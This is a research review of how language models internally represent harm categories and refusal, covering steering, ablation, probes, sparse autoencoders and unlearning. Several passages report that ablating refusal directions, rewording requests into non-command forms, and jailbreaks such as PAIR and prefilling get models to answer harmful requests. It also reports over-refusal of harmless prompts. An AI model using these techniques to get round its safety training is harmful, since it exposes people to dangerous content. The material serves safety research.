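The study that found one dominant direction behind 55 kinds of harm did not rule out that each kind also has its own component, almost a quarter as long as the shared one. The shared-core view holds that such category-specific components affect behaviour. Researchers can test this by removing the part that all the categories share from one category's direction and checking whether the remainder still affects behaviour.

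### Removing the shared part

Park and colleagues ran this test on CatQA's 11 categories in three chat models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each category they built 100 matched pairs of prompts, 20 from each subcategory, keeping only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. The difference between the two average activations, at the last token of the instruction, is the category's harm vector $v_c$. A further 100 pairs, spread about evenly over the categories, give a general harm vector $v_g$ in the same way. The category residual is what remains of $v_c$ after subtracting its projection on $v_g$:

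$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

where $\hat{v}_g$ is $v_g$ scaled to length 1.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with $v_g = (3, 4)$ and $v_c = (6, 3)$. The general vector has length 5, so $\hat{v}_g = (0.6, 0.8)$. The dot product $v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g$ is $3.6 + 2.4 = 6$, so the shared part is $6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8)$ and the residual is $(6, 3) - (3.6, 4.8) = (2.4, -1.8)$. The residual is perpendicular to $v_g$ and has length 3. It is half as long as the shared part, even though the cosine similarity between $v_c$ and $v_g$ is high, at about 0.89.

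Before steering with the residuals, Park and colleagues rescale them all to the same length, a fixed fraction of the length of $v_g$. At a fraction of 0.25, the push in this example is 1.25 units long, less than half the original residual's length of 3. A second category with $v_c = (5, 5)$ would get the same push, although its residual is only 1 unit long. Rescaling makes the categories comparable but hides how large each residual was. The experiment therefore shows what a residual can do at a given strength, which may be more than it does when the model reads an ordinary harmful prompt.

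### Which residuals make harmless prompts look harmful

The first test used the reply-inversion question, to which "Certainly" means the instruction is harmful and "No" means it is harmless. Park and colleagues added each residual to the activations on 100 harmless instructions and counted how many answers changed to "Certainly". The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The residuals for malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had little or no effect.

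The three models ranked the categories in almost the same order. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen. A second set of 100 harmless prompts gave consistent results. Three companies trained these models separately, so the agreement is unlikely to be noise. Some of it may come from the shared taxonomy and test prompts.

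A category may have a harm-related part of its own even if the result is weak. The general vector is close to the average of the 11 category vectors, so the residuals nearly cancel when added together, and some must point the opposite way from the hate-speech residual. A residual that made prompts look less harmful would appear to have no effect, because the model should already answer "No" to harmless instructions.

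In the second test, the researchers added the residuals while the model answered the harmless prompts and counted refusals. The models' rankings agreed less well, with correlations of 0.80 between Gemma and Llama, 0.75 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.59 between Llama and Qwen. The adult-content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked only fifth in Llama.

Within each model, the residuals that raised harm judgements more also tended to cause more refusals (correlations of 0.81 to 0.94), but two of Qwen's residuals broke this pattern. Its hate residual raised harm judgements by 60.6 percentage points and caused refusals on 1.0% of prompts, while its illegal-activity residual raised harm judgements by 5.1 points and caused refusals on 7.1%. If a model had one scale of harm and refused whenever a prompt scored high enough, the hate residual should have caused more refusals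 than the illegal-activity residual. The gap in harm judgements is far too large to be chance, but the gap in refusals is less certain because it is one refusal against seven on about 100 prompts.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

A residual may not act independently of general harm, even though it is perpendicular to the general harm vector. In a third experiment, Park and colleagues added a residual at one layer and measured how closely the activations in later layers aligned with the general harm vectors there. Most residuals increased this alignment more than random perpendicular directions did, and the effect was usually largest when they added the residual in the middle or later layers.

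This is possible because each layer computes something from the activations and adds the result back. Let $g$ be the amount of general harm in an activation and $r$ the amount of the hate residual, and suppose that a later layer computes

$$g' = g + 0.5\,r$$

Adding 2 units of the residual leaves $g$ unchanged at first, but raises it by 1 unit once that later layer has run. Subtracting the projection on $v_g$ removes only what the model already represents as general harm at the layer where the subtraction happens, so anything that later layers will convert into general harm remains.

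Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, had run into the same problem with refusal directions. They used gradient descent to search for directions, rather than subtracting averages. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They found such a direction perpendicular to the usual difference-of-means direction, but ablating either one also weakened the other in later layers.

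They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if ablating $\lambda$ leaves the cosine between the activations and $\mu$ unchanged at every layer, and ablating $\mu$ does the same for $\lambda$:

$$\cos\!\left(x^{(l)}, \mu\right) = \cos\!\left(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\right), \qquad \cos\!\left(x^{(l)}, \lambda\right) = \cos\!\left(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\right)$$

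With this condition added, the search still produced several refusal directions, though each new one was generally less effective than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating four or more of them together produced more harmful answers than ablating the usual direction. Park and colleagues did not test whether their residuals meet this condition, and the later rise in general harm suggests that most would not.

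Wollschläger and colleagues also found whole regions of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from $N$ perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ and contains every mixture of them with non-negative weights:

$$\left\{ \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \geq 0 \right\}$$

With three directions, the cone looks like the space between the three edges that meet at the corner of a room. Every direction inside it should control refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. With more dimensions, the weakest directions in a cone got worse at controlling refusal, and this happened sooner in small models than in large ones.

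The cones are evidence against the idea that refusal has only one dimension, which was part of the appeal of the one-concept view. They are weaker evidence for the shared-core view, because the search used a mixture of harmful prompts and trained every direction towards the same target answers. The results therefore don't link particular dimensions to particular categories, such as hate speech or malware. The dimensions could be several ways of reaching the same general mechanism.

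### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues linked directions to 11 types of request. Seven concern safety or content policy: two general sets of harmful requests, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, and harmless prompts that models refuse because they sound dangerous. The other four are requests that treat the model as a human, leave out necessary information, have no definite answer, or ask for something the model can't do.

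The cosines between these directions are typically 0.4 to 0.6, which makes refusal look quite fragmented, but most of the low values come from comparing a safety type with a non-safety type.

*Cosine similarity between refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B, Joad and colleagues*

| | Crime | Inappropriate topics | Professional advice | Incomplete requests | Treating the model as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
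| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Crime | | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Inappropriate topics | | | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Professional advice | | | | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The directions for the four harm types are very similar, as a large shared core would predict, but not identical. When Joad and colleagues recomputed the hate-speech direction from different samples of hate-speech prompts, the results had a cosine of 0.99 with one another, and the same was true for crime. The cosine of 0.92 between hate speech and crime therefore reflects a small but real difference. The true difference may be larger, because all four directions use the same pool of harmless prompts as a baseline.

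Joad and colleagues liken the directions to a single control knob because steering along any of them had such similar effects. The similarity is partly a result of steering so strongly. At full strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones, and any two directions that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike. At a lower strength, Gemma still refused 91% to 99% of harmful prompts with every direction, but it refused 38–40% of harmless ones with the four non-safety directions and 56–82% with the others.

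Ablation separated the types more clearly. Removing a direction derived from safety refusals almost eliminated refusals of hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics in Gemma, and left at most 11% in Llama and Qwen. For the four non-safety types, refusal rates mostly stayed between 30% and 50%, with a few lower values such as 11% for incomplete requests in Llama. The models evidently can decline requests they can't fulfil without relying on the safety-refusal direction. The same experiment suggests that the harm categories share a common core.

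Another ablation result is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it first appears. On a test set that mixed all 11 types, removing the hate-speech direction from Gemma eliminated only 0.4% of refusals, and removing the crime direction eliminated 14%. But removing the hate-speech direction eliminated only 0.6% of refusals on the safety-related types alone, so it may have been a poor direction to ablate. The results also depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Joad and colleagues built two directions from 32 harmful prompts each, both drawn from a dataset called WildGuardMix. Removing one eliminated 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, and removing the other eliminated 75.8%. Because results vary this much within one dataset, a failure to transfer between categories is weak evidence about how the model represents them.

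### Shared and specific features

A direction can blend several things that the model represents separately. Researchers separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as harassment or a request to translate audio.

For each of the 11 refusal types, Joad and colleagues ranked Gemma's 16,384 features by how much more often they fired on refused prompts than on harmless ones that the model answered. They compared the top 1,000 from each type. At layer 20, 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. Only three features were unique to hate speech and seven to crime, compared with 43 for incomplete requests and 53 for unsupported ones.

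This would suggest a very large core, but the lists are probably too long to measure it. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that the layer-20 dictionary for this model activates only about 91 features per token. A list of 1,000 must therefore include many features that rarely fire, and their positions in the ranking mean little. The features' meanings are also unstable. A language model labelled one feature as detecting requests for malware and doxxing when given crime prompts as examples, but as detecting requests to translate attached media when given unsupported prompts.

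*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller and more causal analysis. For each of seven CatQA categories that the models reliably refused, it identifies the 20 features that contributed most to refusal. Seven features made the list for every category in Gemma-2-2B, and ten did in Llama-3.1-8B. The others made the list for only some categories.

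Suppressing the common features produced far more harmful answers than suppressing the specific ones, even when the specific features came from the category under test. In Llama, suppressing the specific features alone was largely ineffective. But suppressing them did cut the activity of the common features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random sets 100 times as large. Yeo and colleagues infer that features for particular harms, such as violence or drugs, activate a common set of features that produces the refusal.

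This sequence would also explain why category residuals turn into general harm in later layers. It suggests that the category-specific parts come early and the core late, so an experiment's result could depend on which layer it examines. The proportions are less reliable than the order because Yeo and colleagues considered only features that pointed in roughly the same direction as refusal, which favours finding a common set.

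### Clusters of related harms

A middle possibility between one core and 11 separate categories is that related harms share parts that unrelated ones lack. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups in a model's weights. They scored each row of the weight matrices by how much it promoted compliance on harmful prompts compared with matched harmless ones. Setting the highest-scoring rows to zero made the model refuse.

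In Qwen3-8B, the rows for hate and crime overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.445, and those for medical and legal requests with 0.287. No pair across these two clusters exceeded 0.13. For sets of 100 rows, these figures correspond to about 62, 45 and 23 shared rows. Llama-3.1-8B had the same two clusters, but they were less distinct. The grouping makes sense, since hate and crime prompts usually involve malice, while people who ask a chatbot for medical or legal advice usually just want help.

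Whether the clusters describe the model's own organisation is less certain. When Eswar and colleagues scored the rows for the same category with two different methods, the top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3% to 6%, yet deleting either set could produce refusals. The rows that two methods pick for one category can therefore differ far more than the rows that one method picks for hate and for crime. The researchers conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient to produce refusals when deleted. A direct test would build one set from hate and crime prompts together and check whether it works on both, but they leave this to future work.

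Suicide may be a partial exception to the general safety response. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) scrambled the letters of dangerous keywords in prompts to Qwen3-4B and looked for neurons whose activity changed in a way that affected refusal. They identified 50 of the 350,208 neurons for harmful requests in general. When they repeated the procedure with prompts about suicide, the new list shared 66% of those neurons, whereas lists from two random halves of a general prompt set shared 94%. The most important neuron for harmful requests in general was not in the top 500 for suicide.

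Disabling the 50 general neurons even moved 7 of 17 responses about suicide from unclear to a definite refusal. This is weak evidence, from 17 prompts and one small model, but a separate response to suicide is plausible because a person in crisis needs support as well as a refusal. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, in which two existing steering methods handled the self-harm in a request about suicide with a firearm but not the violence. The responses offered crisis guidance and then gave dangerous details about the weapon.

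### Whether the specific parts represent harm

A defender of the one-concept view can accept all these differences but deny that they concern harm. The category-specific parts might encode a prompt's topic or how the model words its refusals, while a single concept still determines what the model treats as harmful.

Refusal directions certainly affect wording. Khindkar and Povarova gave Gemma-2-9B ten prompts about itself, such as a request to reveal its system prompt, and added a direction computed from harmful requests. The model still generally refused, but it gave different reasons. Words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of the same size. The neurons that Liu and colleagues found also mostly control phrasing. Disabling them changed the form of 80% of responses to 520 harmful requests, but the model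 complied with only three requests, each time with disclaimers.

However, wording is a poor explanation for differences between harm categories. When Joad and colleagues steered with the directions for hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and professional advice, most refusals cited safety or ethics for each direction in all three models. The big differences in style were between these refusals and the non-safety types, where a model might say that it has no body or doesn't understand.

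Topic is a more serious alternative. Wang and colleagues' steering method, CAM-Steer, estimates how strongly a prompt involves each of seven harm categories and mixes the categories' safety directions accordingly. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of harmful prompts handled safely from 72.4% to 92.7%. A version with one detector and one direction reached 87.9%, achieving about three quarters of that improvement. Across three models, the category-specific version outperformed the single-direction version by 1.3 to 5.8 percentage points.

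These proportions roughly fit a large core with smaller specific parts. But CAM-Steer's advantage could also come from detecting topics, which would help determine when and how strongly to steer. When Wang and colleagues replaced only the risk estimates with a cruder measure, performance fell by 0.6 to 5.7 points, so much of the advantage may come from better detection.

The category residuals are a better test because each harmful prompt had a harmless partner on a similar topic. Five of the 11 residuals barely affected harm judgements, as the one-concept view predicts if they mostly encode topic. The hate and adult-content residuals are harder to explain that way. Refusal style can't explain why Qwen called so many harmless prompts harmful, because Qwen was answering a question about harm and hardly refused anything when steered with the hate residual. The weaker residuals are also a rough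 control, since steering equally far in those directions did not have this effect.

Still, matched pairs can differ in more than harm. One of the adult-content pairs contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama, and these differ in sexual explicitness as well as in whether the model may write them. The residual could represent explicitness, which then activates a single harm concept in a later layer. The rise in general harm after steering is consistent with this.

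Two further experiments would help settle this. One would add the hate residual while removing the general harm direction from every later layer. If the model still judged harmless prompts to be harmful, hate speech would have a way to trigger that judgement without the shared concept. The other would build a direction from explicit but permissible material, such as questions about sexual health, and check whether it also makes harmless prompts look harmful. If it did, topic alone could explain the adult-content result. Park and colleagues ran neither experiment, so their evidence is compatible with a single judgement of harm that takes different inputs from different categories. Even if the model does make a single judgement, intervening on the shared direction at one layer would leave those inputs intact, and later layers could rebuild the general harm signal from them.

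## The case that harm categories share wording, not meaning

Almost every experiment that links two harm categories starts from a list of harmful prompts, and the people who write these lists tend to reuse wording. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used lists, contain an unusual concentration of alarming language. Terms such as "tutorial" and "step-by-step instructions" recur, and many requests include an explicit criminal purpose, which even unskilled attackers rarely state. In a dataset like this, a request for malware and a request for a bomb may share a sentence pattern and several words, in addition to both being harmful.

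On the surface-cue view, harm categories look alike because they share this wording. The weaker version of the claim is that researchers' probes and directions pick up wording, whatever else the model may represent. The stronger version is that the model's refusals themselves depend on wording.

### Harmless copies of harmful prompts

The main evidence for the modest version comes from *False Sense of Security* by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built CAM-Steer. They trained probes on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate one dataset of malicious prompts from one of ordinary prompts, using the model's last-layer activation at the last token. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

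On new datasets the probes did far worse. After training on BeaverTails and Alpaca, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified only 41.7% of AdvBench prompts as malicious. After training on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama classified 0.4% as malicious. That probe still correctly classified 94.6% of the prompts in Dolly, another collection of ordinary requests, so it was treating nearly everything unfamiliar as benign. Sentence type may be the reason, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would do very well in training and then classify almost all of AdvBench as benign.

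The researchers also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short phrases, not the model's activations. These scored between 84% and 100% on the same data, mostly above 95%. Probes on a model's first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt, scored 94% to 98%. High accuracy on these datasets therefore requires very little understanding.

The central experiment used harmless copies of the malicious prompts. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify these copies as benign, while one that detects the style of the dataset should still classify them as malicious.

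The probes still classified most of the cleaned prompts as malicious. Across 24 combinations of model and training data, accuracy on the cleaned prompts was 63 to 91 percentage points lower than on the originals. In the worst case, a probe for Gemma-3-4B flagged 92% of the cleaned JailbreakBench prompts, all of which were harmless.

To find out what the probes were responding to, the researchers had GPT-4o change the phrasing and sentence structure of the cleaned prompts while keeping their harmless meaning.

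*Accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the benign set (%), Wang and colleagues*

| Model | Dataset | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
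| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional patterns (the phrasing and format typical of malicious datasets) and trigger words. The probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of prompts in the safe half of XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

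The recovery after rewording is weaker evidence than the fall before it. All the reworded prompts were harmless, and these probes tend to classify unfamiliar prompts as harmless, so they might have done the same with reworded harmful prompts. Rewording the original malicious prompts in the same way would have settled whether they do. The cleaning was also imperfect. The researchers asked for replacements that look or sound like the original words, and their own example changes "launder money" to "lauder clothes", which nobody would ask for.

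Still, the result is a serious problem for some of the evidence for a single concept of harm. Shah and colleagues trained their 55 probes on the same kind of contrast, so the single direction they found may largely reflect the style of their two datasets.

### What a misled probe leaves open

A probe can fail in all these ways even if the model represents harm perfectly. Suppose that a model's activations have one coordinate for style and one for harm. Alpaca prompts lie at $(0, 0)$ and AdvBench prompts at $(3, 1)$, so the two datasets differ three times as much in style as in harm. Wang and colleagues used a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both classes. Here the boundary lies halfway between the two points, and the probe flags a prompt when

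$$s = 3 \times \text{style} + 1 \times \text{harm} > 5$$

AdvBench prompts score 10 and Alpaca prompts score 0, so training accuracy is perfect. The probe wrongly flags a cleaned prompt, which has AdvBench style but no harm, because it lies at $(3, 0)$ and scores 9. It also misses a harmful request in everyday style, which lies at $(0, 1)$ and scores 1. Both errors occur even though the harm coordinate is always correct, because style and harm always occur together in the training data and the two datasets differ more in style than in harm.

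Adding cleaned prompts to the benign training examples fixes this. The boundary farthest from both classes then becomes $\text{harm} > 0.5$, which does not depend on style. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes this kind of training, using pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, and reports a substantial improvement in a pilot study.

The same paper reports a more severe failure of ordinary probes. It measures them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, for which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The removal did more than take away a cue, because a probe with nothing left to go on would have scored about 0.5, whereas these probes still separated the two groups well but usually scored the harmless prompts higher.

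Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed probe doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. When they asked three of the chat models whether a prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. They take this as proof that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to capture that understanding. But this test used the original datasets, on which word-count classifiers also do very well. It would have been much more convincing if they had also tested the models on the cleaned prompts.

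### Harm directions in an untrained network

Before training, a language model's weights are random and encode nothing about harm, so any harm direction that researchers find at that point must come from the wording of their prompts. This makes an untrained network a useful control. Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi used one in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, which follows harm directions through the whole training of a model.

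The experiment used 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from random weights to the finished chat model. Each checkpoint yielded difference-of-means directions for seven BeaverTails categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each direction compared 1,000 harmful training prompts with harmless Alpaca instructions. A general harm direction came from a balanced mixture of the categories.

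AUROC was very high even near the start of training. This is possible because even a random network turns different words into different activations, so datasets with different vocabularies can be told apart. All seven categories then followed nearly the same path through training, but because the scores were high so early, this agreement is only weak evidence for a single concept of harm.

Pace and colleagues next had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. For some categories, early scores fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even in the untrained network. An untrained network cannot represent the meaning of either category, so some cue other than vocabulary, perhaps sentence structure, must have survived the rewriting.

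The untrained network scored near chance only when the researchers compared malicious prompts with their cleaned copies, both taken from *False Sense of Security*. Scores on this comparison then rose over training, as one would expect if the model gradually learns what harm is. When the researchers used the cleaned and reworded copies instead, early scores were high again because the harmful and harmless prompts differed in phrasing.

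The rise during training is good evidence against the claim that these directions capture only style. Pace and colleagues computed the directions from BeaverTails and Alpaca, without matched prompts, and at later checkpoints the directions still ranked malicious prompts above harmless copies with the same structure. This is consistent with the high false-alarm rates Wang and colleagues found. In the two-coordinate example, malicious prompts score 10 and their cleaned copies score 9. The ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but the probe flags every cleaned prompt because both scores exceed the threshold of 5.

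### How much of the category structure is wording

The OLMo study also compared the seven directions with one another. In the finished model, the directions for drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence are fairly similar. Those for hate speech and discrimination differ somewhat from this group, and privacy is the clear outlier. Privacy is also the farthest from the general harm direction, and hate speech is distant from it too, but less so.

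Some of this pattern is already visible in the untrained network, where it can only reflect the prompts. This makes the pattern weaker evidence than it would normally be for the shared-core view, with privacy and hate speech having large parts of their own. The biggest changes came in roughly the first 100,000 training steps, and the arrangement was mostly stable afterward. During supervised fine-tuning, privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm, but the differences between categories remained.

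Privacy's place outside the main group is particularly doubtful. Its prompts stood out in the untrained network even after rewriting, so they must have some distinctive form, and that form could also set the privacy direction apart. It can't be the whole explanation, because the violence prompts stood out just as persistently and violence belongs to the main group. Pace and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the dataset, how its annotators labelled prompts, or a real difference in how the model represents privacy.

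For hate speech there is better evidence of a real difference, because the hate residual that Park and colleagues tested came from matched pairs.

### When harm directions begin to steer

A direction that only reflects wording might classify prompts well without affecting what the model does. Pace and colleagues therefore used directions from six checkpoints to steer the finished chat model, which refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and ordinary questions.

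Directions from the earliest checkpoints made the model incoherent, and rescaling them to a suitable size didn't make them control refusal reliably. From about 100,000 training steps onwards, small pushes along the directions changed the refusal rate predictably. Directions from the checkpoints after pretraining and its text-based extensions worked much better. Pushing towards harm could make the model refuse nearly everything, while pushing away from it lowered refusals only modestly.

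This shows that the later directions have some connection with the model's behaviour. High probe scores could not show this, because even the direction from the untrained network eventually scored well as a classifier on later checkpoints, though it cannot have represented harm when the researchers computed it.

The failure of the early directions is less informative. Training changes what each coordinate of an activation represents, so a direction from an early checkpoint may fail in the finished model for that reason alone. Directions taken after about 1,000 and 10,000 steps, for example, worked as classifiers throughout pretraining but got worse after chat training. Some of the apparent emergence of a usable harm direction may just be the coordinates becoming stable.

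Steering along a direction for some feature of wording could also cause refusals if the model had learned to associate that feature with refusing, so successful steering does not prove that a direction represents harm.

### Whether refusal depends on sounding like an instruction

An analysis posted on an AI forum argues that the refusal direction mostly tracks how much a prompt looks like a typical instruction. The analysis covers nine models, from 82 million to 8 billion parameters, and derives a direction for each from 15 pairs of refusing and complying phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course".

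The test used 20 sets of four sentences. In one set, two sentences ask for a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle, and two state that people can make bombs or candles in some way. Only the key words change within each pair, so the design separates harmfulness from sentence type. Sentence type affected position along the direction far more than harmful content did. Partial eta squared, which measures how much variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.638 for sentence type and 0.083 for harmful content. In 77% of the sets, the harmless version scored higher than the harmful one.

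Several features of the forum analysis's method weaken its conclusion. It averages activations over all the tokens in a sentence, so changing one or two words affects the average much less than changing the whole sentence. It also derives its direction from phrases that a model might use in a reply, whereas Arditi and colleagues derive their refusal direction from instructions. The analysis reports no steering or ablation with its own direction, so its findings may not apply to the refusal direction.

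It also interprets high scores inconsistently, as compliance when explaining what the direction represents but as refusal when explaining why rewording a request can get past a model's safeguards. If high scores mean compliance, a candle should score higher than a bomb, so the supposedly inverted result is what a direction sensitive to harm would produce.

A second direction, built from the differences between harmful and harmless instructions, also responded mostly to sentence type. The analysis presents this as a sign that harm has no single direction, but its method, principal component analysis, may miss a shared one. The method finds the axis along which the differences vary most, and the standard version first subtracts the average difference, where a component common to bombs, ransomware and fraud would appear.

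Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Mood Matters* that refusal depends on sentence form. They rewrote the same harmful requests in eight grammatical forms and found that all 16 models they tested refused less reliably when a request was not a command. They also found an internal feature for imperative sentences in Gemma-2-2B. Amplifying it made the model refuse every harmful request it had previously answered, while amplifying random features did this only about 18% of the time.

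The imbalance probably comes from training data. Klerings and colleagues examined the post-training datasets of three open model families and found that commands made up 59% to 87% of the user prompts they classified as either commands or questions. When they trained a model on safety examples in more varied grammatical forms, its refusals depended much less on form.

These experiments only partly support the stronger version of the surface-cue view. Amplifying the imperative feature made the model refuse only about half to two-thirds of harmless requests on sensitive topics, and there was no sign that commands alone cause refusal in a control with everyday requests. Klerings and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on both harmfulness and form. They also trained probes to detect harm using only commands, then tested them on all eight forms. Accuracy stayed around 70%, compared with 50%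 for guessing, so the models' internal signal of harm was modest but did not depend on the grammar that weakened their refusals.

### Probes trained on matched wording

If alarming wording misleads probes because it always accompanies harm in their training data, the fairest test is to train them on prompts where it doesn't. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, which contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. For instance, a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. The study tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training data and compared it with a classifier that used only the text.

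The best text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, while probes on four base models reached 0.878 to 0.931. The activations therefore contained information about harm that the text classifier could not get from the wording, and the models had acquired it before any chat or safety training.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on new prompts from OR-Bench, which contains both toxic requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, a margin of 0.03 to 0.20. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Some of the false alarms may be disagreements about borderline requests, because the "harmless"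 labels came from OR-Bench's own moderation process.

This is partial evidence against the surface-cue view. It rules out the claim that activations contain nothing about harm beyond individual words, but it doesn't establish how large the additional signal is or whether different harms share it. Tsatsos pooled many kinds of harm, while Pace and colleagues compared categories using unmatched Alpaca prompts. Matched pairs like those of Park and colleagues would allow a more direct test. A researcher could train a probe on malware requests and harmless programming requests in the same form, then try it on hateful and friendly posts about the same groups. If the probe still ranked the hateful posts as more harmful, shared wording would be a poor explanation.

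## Whether safety taught on some harms protects against others

Developers can't write training examples for every harm users might ask about, so safety training has to protect against requests it never covered. The one-concept view predicts that safety training on theft will also protect against bomb-making and hate speech. The shared-core view predicts partial protection. The surface-cue view predicts protection only where the new requests, or the answers to them, share wording with the training examples.

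### The ripple effect of unlearning

*From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging result, a "ripple effect" in which a model that unlearns how to commit theft may also unlearn how to build a bomb without being trained to.

They took the 200 standard requests in HarmBench, chose 100 at random for training and kept the other 100 for testing. For each training request, an uncensored model wrote a harmful answer and GPT-4o wrote a refusal, and the researchers checked both by hand. They added 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general abilities, but no jailbreaks. Their method, Safe Unlearning, minimises

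$$L = \alpha L_{\text{harm}} + \gamma L_{\text{refuse}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

$L_{\text{refuse}}$ is low when the model finds the written refusals likely, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when it finds the replies in the ordinary conversations likely. The unlearning comes from $L_{\text{harm}}$. If $\rho$ is the probability of a harmful answer under the new model divided by its probability under the original one, the loss for that answer is

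$$L_{\text{harm}} = -\log \sigma(-\beta \log \rho) = \log(1 + \rho^{\beta})$$

where $\beta$ is a setting that the researchers choose. With $\beta = 1$, the loss starts at 0.69, because $\rho$ is 1 before training, and falls to about 0.01 once the answer is 100 times less likely. The loss flattens out near zero, so training stops pushing when the answer is already improbable, and this limits the damage to everything else the model can do.

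For comparison, the researchers trained other models with refusal fine-tuning, which uses $L_{\text{refuse}}$ and $L_{\text{retain}}$ but not $L_{\text{harm}}$, and with circuit breakers, which disrupt the activations behind harmful answers. They attacked all the models with ten hand-written jailbreaks, prefilling, and several automated methods. The most effective of these against the unlearned models was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

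*Attack success rate and refusals of harmless questions on Llama-3.1-8B (%), Zhang and colleagues*

| Training | Manual jailbreaks, seen requests | Manual jailbreaks, unseen requests | Prefilling, unseen requests | PAIR, unseen requests | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 65.4 | 67.8 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 4.0 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 56.0 | 54.3 | 88.0 | 69.0 | 4.4 |
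| Safe Unlearning | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 5.2 |

Safe Unlearning protected against unseen requests almost as well as against those in its training data. Under manual jailbreaks, the spillover ratio from seen to unseen requests was 0.99. Results were similar on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, where success rates on unseen requests fell from 42–46% to below 1%. The gap was larger on Mistral-7B, where PAIR succeeded on 17% of seen requests and 26% of unseen ones.

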